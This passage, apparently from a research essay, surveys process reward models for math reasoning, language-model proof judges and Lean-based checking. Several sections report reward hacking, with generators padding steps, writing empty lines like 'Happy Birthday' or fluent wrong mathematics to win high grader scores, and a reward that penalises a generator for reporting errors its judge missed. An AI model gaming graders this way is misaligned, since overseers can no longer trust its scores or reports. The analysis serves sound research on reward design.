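Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that some steps were faulty. A faulty step might contradict an earlier one, leave out a necessary condition or confidently state something false. The test has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the alterations correct, so a small share of the labels may be wrong.

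People scored 83.8 on a combined measure of judging right and wrong steps, while the best of 25 models scored 68.8 and random guessing gets 50. The separate pass rates for right and wrong steps are more informative. The Qwen figures here come from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Song and colleagues.

| Grader | Right steps passed, % | Wrong steps passed, % |
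|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0 | 87.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a grader | 82.9 | 41.8 |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1 | 20.3 |

The first of these PRMs passes 95% of right steps and 87% of wrong ones, so a pass is very weak evidence that a step is right. Skywork-7B has the opposite fault and rejects most right steps. These rates depend on the score threshold for passing a step, so a PRM might rank steps quite well and still pass too many.

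Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. A PRM that learns to predict each label separately can do fairly well by leaning towards "correct". They therefore trained on pairs of steps that continue the same solution, one right and one wrong, and minimised

loss = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the right and the wrong step, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so raising both gains nothing. With this method, the share of wrong steps that passed on *PRMBench* fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, without any new human labels.

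This result favours the reading that correctness was the target and the signal was noisy. Graders had already rejected steps like these, and using their labels better helped the PRM catch more of them, so much of the leniency came from how the PRM learned and not from what people approved. The support is limited because *PRMBench* also draws on PRM800K, so the test resembles the training data. In addition, most of the added pairs used a later step of the same solution as the "wrong" one. Such a step may be true but come too early, so the PRM was partly learning which steps belong at a given point. The experiment also does not rule out blind spots that the PRM learned from its graders, because those graders never saw the altered steps.

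### Changing the wording or the mathematics

If a PRM scores appearance, its scores should change when only the wording is altered but not when only the mathematics is. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two PRMs, using altered solutions from *ProcessBench*. The table shows the average change in each PRM's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
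|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

These averages do not support a conclusion as strong as Tiwari and colleagues' claim that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Qwen's score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed, even though the solution stayed the same word for word and was therefore just as fluent. Rewording hardly changed either PRM's scores.

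Still, the PRMs respond to validity unevenly. An unfounded assumption lowered a solution's Skywork score by only 0.15. The evidence on swapped questions is unclear, because the paper's text describes Skywork as the stricter of the two PRMs but the paper's averages suggest the reverse. In the rewording test, a language model wrote the new versions, which were presumably as fluent as the old ones, so the test cannot show how a PRM treats valid but clumsy working.

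We would expect a noisy measure of correctness to be more sensitive to some errors than to others. But a human grader in a hurry would probably also notice a wrong number sooner than a stray assumption, so the pattern is consistent with a measure of graders' approval too.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 solutions in ways that should not affect their correctness. They added redundant steps, reordered steps that did not depend on one another, or inserted confident phrases such as "clearly". They then measured how closely the scores of five PRMs correlated with whether the final answer was right. Confident phrases lowered the correlation by at most 0.02. Reordering lowered it from 0.38 to about 0.23 for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. Redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions.

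The last two results look like plain cases of rewarding appearance, but each has a more innocent explanation. Suppose a solution's score is the average of its step scores. As Shihab and colleagues show, adding *m* steps with average score *r*′ to a solution of *k* steps with average score *r* changes the total by

(*m* ÷ (*k* + *m*)) × (*r*′ − *r*).

Averaging step scores can reward padding even if the PRM makes no mistakes, giving 1 to every correct step and 0 to every wrong one. A four-step solution with one error scores 0.75. Adding four true restatements raises its score to 0.875.

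Reordering the steps of a solution should not change a judgment of whether each step is correct, as long as each still comes after the ones it relies on. It can change a forecast of success, because the chance of success after three steps depends on which three they are. The two PRMs that reordering affected most, *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork, both estimate the chance of success.

Shihab and colleagues also counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, regardless of its steps. How much this matters depends on the problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition questions that Shihab and colleagues also used. However, a language model made that judgment. When people checked solutions to harder problems for Guo and colleagues, they found sound reasoning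 behind only half of the right answers.

### How adding up step rewards favours more steps

Tests of trained process reward models (PRMs) use solutions that nobody wrote to get high scores from them. Training a generator on a PRM's scores is a harder test, because the generator will produce more of whatever the PRM overrates.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran an early, clear version of this test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, rewarding it either for right answers alone or for both right answers and high step scores from a PRM trained on rollouts. Before training, the generator solved 24.9% of MATH test problems. Rewarding right answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and then kept falling.

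The cause was arithmetic. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward for a solution of *K* steps was

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_K + 5 × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if not),

with each step score *r* between 0 and 1. No step can lower this total, so every additional step raises it. Six idle steps that score 0.9 each are worth 5.4, more than a right answer. In one example, the generator had to find the tenth term of a sequence and wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and so on. Eventually its steps were single words and emoji with scores of about 0.1 to 0.2, but even these added something. The total came to 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps.

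"Understand pattern" is not incorrect, and many of the steps that this generator learned to repeat were true, so the PRM did not necessarily mistake empty steps for correct ones. Suppose again that a PRM never errs, giving 0 to each line that states something false and 1 to every other line. The following table compares three ways of combining its scores.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Worst step |
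|---|---|---|---|
| Three true lines that reach the answer | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The same, plus seven true but idle lines | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three lines, one of them false | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The same, plus seven true but idle lines | 9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| One line that makes no claim | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

If step scores are summed, a padded wrong solution can beat a concise right one by 9 to 3, even when every step is judged accurately. Padding is therefore no evidence that the generator was rewarded for steps that would be approved rather than for correct ones, because rewarding the number of correct steps would also lead to padding. The reward doesn't measure progress, because a process reward model (PRM) that only distinguishes correct from incorrect steps has no separate score for correct steps that don't advance the solution.

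Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

reward for step *k* = min(*r*ₖ − η, 0).

If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.7, so extra steps can never help. The second remedy pays each step the difference *r*ₖ − *r*ₖ₊₁ between its own score and the next one's. The last step gets only the reward for the answer, and the step before it keeps its full score. From step *k* onwards the differences add up to

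(*r*ₖ − *r*ₖ₊₁) + (*r*ₖ₊₁ − *r*ₖ₊₂) + … + *r*_{K−1} = *r*ₖ.

Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score and the final answer, but no longer with the scores of later steps. Premise 2 of the argument from reward to content, that labels reward each step for meeting its own condition, requires credit to be assigned in roughly this way. Accuracy with both remedies was 31.4%, less than a percentage point above the accuracy from rewarding only correct final answers. The remedies undid the damage, but the step scores added little for this generator.

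### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a solution the score of its worst step. Every step up to the worst one shares that score, and later steps get no credit, so padding a solution doesn't raise its score. The PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, so the experiment is more relevant to human grading than one with a PRM trained on rollouts. The generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5% accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems before training.

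Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed by the 25th update, and by the 80th the average had fallen to about 30%. The generator had learned to write general remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, without solving it. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only right answers were rewarded.

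The rule delayed the problem but did not prevent it. Around the 270th update, the PRM's scores rose while accuracy dropped sharply, and in every run that relied on the PRM alone, the generator eventually exploited it. It would write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and receive a high score. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for such a line cannot reflect the fact that no solution will follow.

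The last row of the table above suggests a further explanation. A line that makes no claim has no error in it, so under the worst-step rule it ties with a perfect solution. For a generator that makes at least one mistake in half of its attempts, trying to solve the problem earns 0.5 on average, while saying nothing earns 1. A flawless judge of correctness would create the same incentive. (Under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, a grader would surely have marked "Happy Birthday" Bad. A PRM trained on their labels had probably seen nothing like it.)

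Checking some final answers removes the incentive, since an empty solution has no right answer. Cheng and colleagues checked the generator's final answers on a tenth of its 8,000 training problems and used the PRM's scores on all of them. This produced their best average, 53.3%, but nearly all of the lead came from one test set, AMC23. On the other four, the three ways of training averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. Stability is the more secure benefit, but in a run with a different base model and doubled step rewards, training still collapsed within five updates. The generator had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and these passed both the answer check and the PRM.

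### High scores without right answers

The clearest case of a PRM giving high scores to incorrect work comes from Tiwari and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, using a PRM's scores as the only reward. They ran the training once with a Qwen PRM and once with a Skywork PRM.

With the Qwen PRM and the worst-step rule, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The generator produced the same single sentence for every problem, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is another empty solution that contains nothing false.

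The Skywork PRM is different. A solution's reward was the PRM's score for the last step, which is meant to estimate the chance of a right answer. Accuracy never got above 4%, so an accurate PRM would have given nearly all of these solutions a score close to 0. Instead, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 as the generator produced elaborate but wrong mathematics.

Tiwari and colleagues then had a language model reword the trained generator's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same. Before training, the generator's average score on these problems was 0.246, and after training it was 0.641. Rewording brought it down to 0.472, so

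(0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43,

or 43% of the gain, depended on wording. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02, although that test used a larger version of the PRM. A weakness for certain phrases can thus be almost invisible in ordinary text and become important once training has searched for those phrases. The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but with accuracy so low it is doubtful that much of it came from better mathematics.

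The generator could solve hardly any of these problems to begin with, so there were few correct solutions to reward, and even an accurate PRM might not have raised accuracy much. The experiment shows that the PRM gives wrong solutions high scores, but not that it would score them above correct ones if it were given both.

Agrawal and colleagues explain why training magnifies such errors. In a standard set-up, the generator earns the PRM's score *r* but pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its original behaviour. The best it can do is to write each step with probability

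new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r* ÷ β).

Suppose a true line and a false line start out equally likely, and the PRM scores the true one 0.8 and the false one 0.9. With β at 0.1, the false line becomes 2.7 times as likely as the true one. With β at 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. A scoring error of 0.1 on a single line would hardly affect a PRM's results on *PRMBench*.

False passes also do more harm than false rejections when a PRM selects among finished solutions. Let *p* be the share of a generator's solutions that are correct, and suppose a PRM passes all of those and a share α of the wrong ones. However many solutions it has to choose from, the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches

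*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)α).

If half the solutions are correct and a fifth of the wrong ones pass, at most 83% of the passing solutions are correct. A PRM that passes no wrong solutions but rejects many correct ones does not have this limit, because with enough attempts a correct solution will pass.

The Skywork result rules out the view that the PRM's score tracked correctness with purely random noise, since a generator cannot learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern. The people who built the PRM may still have been aiming at correct solutions and missed, as Granny may misjudge a flower, but their aim is distinct from what the training selected. In this run, false working survived because the PRM scored it highly, and the generator behaved like the kimu that walk towards a red flag among the snorf. Millikan's reply is that such a line may still be a false claim about numbers, but this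 requires that true lines made the later working succeed. The PRM's score was the only reward and almost no answers were right, so there was little such success to explain. The reply has more force for the run in which Cheng and colleagues also checked some final answers, because true lines helped to earn that part of the reward.

### People as the graders

None of these experiments rewarded a generator directly for human approval, and PRMs are an imperfect stand-in for people, who would not accept "Thank you" as a solution. The people who took the *PRMBench* test made some mistakes but did much better than any PRM.

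One way to test whether training on people's verdicts teaches a generator to be convincing instead of correct is to see whether people then pass a larger share of its wrong steps. A rise would not be enough to show this, because it can also happen when training removes only the errors that graders catch. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 steps, 60 of them false, and suppose that graders always pass 20 of the false steps because of a shared blind spot and always reject the other 40. If training only removes the steps that graders reject, their pass rate for false steps rises from 33% to 100%, even though a smaller share of the generator's steps is false than before.

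Both readings of the reward predict that rise. They differ on whether the number of approved false steps also grows, for example from 20 to 50, as the generator finds more steps in the blind spot. Researchers would need an independent check to count these steps. They would also have to separate how easy a step is to check from how persuasive it is. If a generator learns to write short, fully explained steps, its steps become more likely to be approved, but its mistakes may also become easier to see.

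### Step rewards in current training

Exploitation of this kind is one reason step rewards play a smaller part in training than Lightman and colleagues' results might have suggested. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model lists PRMs among its unsuccessful approaches. They also cite the report on the risk that a generator will exploit rewards produced by a neural network.

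Accounts of current practice differ. Yang and colleagues describe a common recipe for mathematics in which only the final answer counts, and they treat learned scores as proxies to use in tasks whose answers can't be checked. Agrawal and colleagues call PRMs a key ingredient of modern reasoning systems, but one of the reports they cite there is DeepSeek's. Shihab and colleagues list seven recent systems that they say assign credit to intermediate steps, including Nemotron-Cascade 2, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They count PRMs as only one way of doing this, and several of the systems have a model learn from its own outputs, so readers can't tell from the list how many use a PRM.

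When math problems have known answers, a trainer can largely do without step rewards, or can use them and check final answers to limit the damage. Proofs and open-ended problems have no final answer to look up, so a trainer needs step scores more and cannot use the remedy that worked best for Cheng and colleagues.

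## Steps graded by language models and by proof checkers

People cannot grade every line of the proofs that language models now write, so trainers have turned to language models and proof checkers. A language model can give reasons for accepting or rejecting a step, which someone can then check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a line only if it follows by fixed rules, however convincing it looks. Changing the grader may still only change which errors are missed.

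### How a language model judges steps

The simplest model judge is a language model that, without extra training, is given a problem and a numbered solution and prompted to check each step and name the first wrong one. PRMs that the Qwen team trained on labels from such a judge located errors better than those trained on rollouts, but worse than those trained on human labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) adds two passes after a model has verified a solution step by step. The first produces a critique of the verification, covering both the errors it missed and the correct steps it rejected. The second merges the verification and the critique into a revised version.

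Researchers can also train the judge. *ProofVerifier* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, using a binary reward and a large collection of labelled, human-audited proofs. If a reward like this depends only on the verdict, the steps in the judge's explanation go ungraded, just as the reasoning steps of a generator do when it is trained only on final answers.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

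In January 2026 *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often language-model judges reach the right verdict for bad reasons. The judges chose the better of two answers to a question and explained why. A language model then compared their explanations with human-written critiques. The explanation was flawed in 26.10% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% from a smaller judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a judge preferred the right answer about the causes of the French Revolution because it was better organised, and said both answers were factually correct. The human critic had preferred it because the other answer contained historical errors.

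"Flawed" covers more than "invalid" here. A critique also fails if it is true but trivial, and it may fail if it gives a good reason that the human critic did not think of. Still, high rates are unsurprising when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge finds the real reason in a share *k* of cases and tosses a coin in the rest. The share of its right verdicts that are lucky guesses is

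((1 − *k*) ÷ 2) ÷ (*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2) = (1 − *k*) ÷ (1 + *k*).

If *k* is 0.6, a quarter of the right verdicts are guesses, which is close to the figure for Gemini.

The same paper found few such mismatches in solutions to mathematics problems, which are hard to get right by luck because so many answers are possible. But a model judging a proof has only two possible verdicts, so it can more easily be right by luck. *AdvancedMathBench* had models judge 888 proofs and compared their reasons with experts' annotations. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. The average drop across all the models tested was 12.3 percentage points.

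Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts seems to help. A judge trained on verdicts alone rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs in a held-out set. When the reward also depended on how well its reasons matched the experts', it rejected 72.1%. The set has only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most. Rewarding the reasons is in effect process supervision for the judge, and it leaves open who grades those reasons when no expert has annotated the proof.

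### Grading the grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs. Mathematicians first scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The model then listed the problems it found in a proof and gave a score *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score. The model could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but listing a flaw that wasn't there.

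Experts therefore also scored some of the judge's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. The judge's reward became

(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × (the meta-verifier's score for the analysis),

provided that the analysis had the required format. If every flaw the judge reports is imaginary, the analysis should now earn nothing, even if *s*′ is right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the judge's scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier produced these quality figures, and the judge had trained to score well with it, so new marks from experts would have been stronger evidence.

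The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that the judge reports. If the judge reports none, the meta-verifier is instructed to treat the analysis as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. To catch missed errors, Shao and colleagues have the judge analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier review every flaw it reports. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets the label 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

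Repetition helps only if the judge does not miss the same errors every time. *AdvancedMathBench* allows a rough test of this. Its best trained judge accepted 23.0% of the invalid proofs in the held-out set in a single pass, and still accepted 15.0% when eight separate passes all had to approve a proof. If every invalid proof had the same chance of being accepted and the passes were independent, the second figure would have been 0.23⁸, or less than one in 100,000. So most of the invalid proofs it accepted probably contain errors that this judge misses nearly every time.

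Shao and colleagues then used the judge to train a generator, which wrote a proof and scored it. If *s* is now the judge's score for the proof and *s*′ the generator's own, the reward is

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × (the quality of the self-assessment).

The table gives the reward when the quality is 1.

| Proof | Judge's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
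| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, but the judge misses the error | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, but the judge misses the error | 1 | 0 | 0.76 at most |

Reporting an error in its own proof increases the generator's reward if the judge has also found the error. If the judge has missed it, correctly reporting the error lowers the reward by at least 0.24. The generator's self-assessment is therefore scored against the judge's assessment, and against the truth only as far as the judge is right.

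In practice the judge was often right. Experts marked the system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The problems it solved fully were the ones whose proofs passed all 64 of the judge's checks.

The regress of graders ends with people. Experts supplied the first labels for the judge and the meta-verifier, and experts marked the final proofs. The arrangement saves work because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, but when a flaw goes unreported, the next grader has nothing to check. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. The reward also covers the proof as a whole, so this system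 does not give individual steps their own standard, even if the judge discusses them carefully.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe how a proof in Lean begins with a goal, the statement to be proved, and proceeds by commands called tactics. A goal comes with the hypotheses that the proof may use. For example, in

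*p* = 4800 ÷ 4 ⊢ *p* = 1200

the hypothesis is on the left and the statement still to be proved is on the right. A tactic replaces a goal with new goals, or closes it. One tactic can substitute the hypothesis, which leaves 4800 ÷ 4 = 1200, and another can close that goal by calculation. The goal state is the list of goals still open at a given point, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

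The tactics also build a formal object that represents the whole proof. In Lean's logic, each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the finished object has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a whole number when the programmer has declared that it will. It makes no difference to this check who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is. A false line can get through only if the kernel has a bug or the axioms are at fault. (Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that closes any goal with a warning, so trainers have to reject proofs that use it.)

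When Lean accepts a tactic that replaces goal *G* with goals *G*₁ to *G*ₖ, it can build a proof of *G* from proofs of *G*₁ to *G*ₖ. The new goals may still be false. For example, a tactic can replace the goal "7 divides 1200 or 10 divides 1200" with "7 divides 1200". Lean accepts this step as valid because a proof of the new goal would prove the original, but the step leads to a dead end because 7 does not divide 1200.

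Kim and Yun used Lean's checks of tactics to train generators that write Lean. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get another. A sound tactic's score can therefore depend on what the generator writes after it, so whether the whole proof passes still affects the step reward. But Kim and Yun did not add later tactics' scores to a tactic's own, because later successes could then make up for a bad step. Training became unstable when they tried this.

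The method raised one generator's success rate on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, the rate hardly changed, going from 19.1% to 19.0%. Kim and Yun report that, in most settings, rewarding tactics worked better than rewarding only complete proofs.

These gains are modest, but this system fits premise 3, that step labels reward correctness, better than any other described so far. The system that writes the steps receives the rewards, and the verdict on a tactic depends on whether it is a sound move in Lean, not on whether a reader finds it convincing. *G*⁺ could not keep its private code here, because Lean rejects 48 × 100 = 4801 no matter what the generator does with it next.

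### From sentences to formal statements

Most generators write their steps in ordinary language, which Lean cannot parse. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to translate each step of a solution into a Lean statement whose proof would show that the step is correct. The step's premises become the hypotheses, and its conclusion becomes the goal. A second model, trained to write Lean proofs, then tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. Each step ends in one of four states: no check was needed, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or every proof attempt failed.

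Liu and colleagues obtained 43,652 steps from solutions to 500 competition problems. They translated 30,809 of these (71%) into valid Lean and proved 25,017 of the translated statements (81%). An unproved statement may still be true, since the prover may have missed a proof or the translation may be wrong. They therefore trained a small network to predict from the sequence of states whether the final answer was right. They used the checker's verdicts as evidence about the outcome and did not train a generator on them.

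Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write five solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution the small network scored highest was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and 60.0% for the two scores combined. The states evidently contain some information that the PRM's forecasts lack.

In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a reduction of 60%, and the generator concludes that it originally cost $36. The formal version is

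sale = 14.40, sale = 0.4 × original ⊢ original = 36.

Lean checks the division, but a pupil is more likely to make a mistake in converting "60% off" to 0.4, and the translator did that conversion. If the generator had answered $24 and the translator had written 0.6, Lean would have accepted the step.

Putting earlier lines among the hypotheses also means that Lean checks only whether a step follows from them, not whether it is true. For example, the faulty solution goes from 48 × 25 = 4800 ÷ 5 to a product of 960. If the translator calls the product *p* and takes *p* = 4800 ÷ 5 as a hypothesis, Lean will accept *p* = 960. If the translator instead uses the false equation itself as a hypothesis, Lean can prove any statement, including that the product is 7.

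Even a translation that keeps every symbol can change what a line means. *G*⁺ writes the line "4801 ÷ 4 = 1200". Lean discards the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so the line is a theorem if the translator treats the numbers as natural numbers and false if it treats them as fractions.

A person or another system has to judge whether the formal statement matches the sentence, because the sentence is not in Lean's language and Lean cannot check it. A formal definition of what the sentence means would itself have to be checked for faithfulness. Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated 80.9% of the translations good and 18.6% poor. This leaves an approval problem like the one for human graders, but a smaller one, because a person who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement, which is usually much shorter than its proof.

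In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had one model write each sentence of a proof together with a matching Lean step. Every step from the first Lean failure onwards counts as incorrect, and a second model decides whether that failure is a mathematical error or only a formal one. This produced 152,005 step labels without human graders.

To test the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 99 of the proofs, without their labels, to another language model and asked it to find the first error. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then discarded proofs whose first failure seemed to be only formal. When they checked two large classes of the remaining errors, the model still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps in each class to be sound. They accept that most of these steps were correct and that their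 Lean versions had failed for formal reasons. Although a Lean proof is strong evidence for a sentence that matches it, a failed one is much weaker evidence that the sentence is wrong.

The labels were still useful. A judge with 4 billion parameters trained on them scored higher on *Hard2Verify* than one trained in the same way on the human labels in PRM800K (72.8 against 63.1), but lower on *ProcessBench* (74.9 against 83.0). The two judges also trained on different solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Lean. Part of the difference on *ProcessBench* may come from true steps with a missing justification, because Lean rejects a step if the proof supplied for it has a gap, while the *ProcessBench* annotators accepted some steps with gaps.

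Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, instead use formal checks during generation. Their generator writes a sentence and a formal version of it, then receives the result of the check before it continues. The reward depends on format, sparing use of the checker and the final answer, so passing a check adds nothing to it. When preparing training examples, they sometimes had a model change what the sentence said to match the result of the formal check.

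Cao and colleagues also report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with right answers. That share is surprisingly high, given how rarely invalid reasoning seemed to lead to right answers on MATH-500. The problems differed, but faulty translations probably account for some of the 39.3%.

### Numbers that the axioms do not rule out

Even if the translation is faithful and the proof is sound, a philosopher can still ask whether the proved statement is about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The usual first-order axioms for arithmetic, which generalise about numbers but not about properties of numbers, are also all true in structures that contain extra "numbers", called unintended models.

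To see why, add a new name *c* to the language, along with the infinitely many axioms

*c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2, …

Any finite selection of these sentences is true of the ordinary numbers if *c* names a large enough one. By the compactness theorem, a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. So all the axioms of arithmetic hold in some structure where *c* is greater than every ordinary number. Putnam's permutation argument only rearranges the numbers, but this structure is different from the ordinary one.

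For most of the steps discussed so far, the extra numbers make no difference. The axioms prove every true equation between particular numbers, so 48 × 100 = 4800 holds in every model and 48 × 100 = 4801 in none. Only more general claims, such as the claim that a particular equation has no solution, can be true in some models and false in others. An equation with no ordinary solution may still be solved by one of the extra numbers.

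Lean's logic is richer than first-order logic, and its principle of induction covers all properties of numbers. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that axioms of this kind completely determine the structure of the numbers. A sceptic will object that this assumes we already understand "all properties", and that the axioms can again allow the extra numbers if the phrase covers fewer properties than we intended. Lean's rules do not settle what the phrase covers, because any consistent set of mechanically checkable rules that includes arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers undecided.

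Another reply is based on calculation. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that in a countable model with extra numbers, no program can compute addition. If "+" has to mean something we can calculate, only the ordinary numbers are left. But a program computes a sum only if it stops after finitely many steps, and the sceptic can ask what fixes the meaning of "finitely many".

In Charles Parsons's reply, two speakers each apply induction to any property that either can express, and they can then prove that their numbers match. This shows that they agree, but a sceptic who interprets their whole conversation from outside can still suppose that both are talking about an unintended model.

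The sceptic also needs the notion of a finite number. A derivation is a finite list of lines, so anyone who can describe what Lean checks, or state the compactness theorem, already understands the notion that the sceptic doubts we can grasp. This does not explain how anyone comes to refer to the ordinary numbers, but it suggests that the difficulty is not specific to generators. If unintended models do not stop a pupil from making claims about ordinary numbers, they are no reason to think that a generator cannot make such claims.
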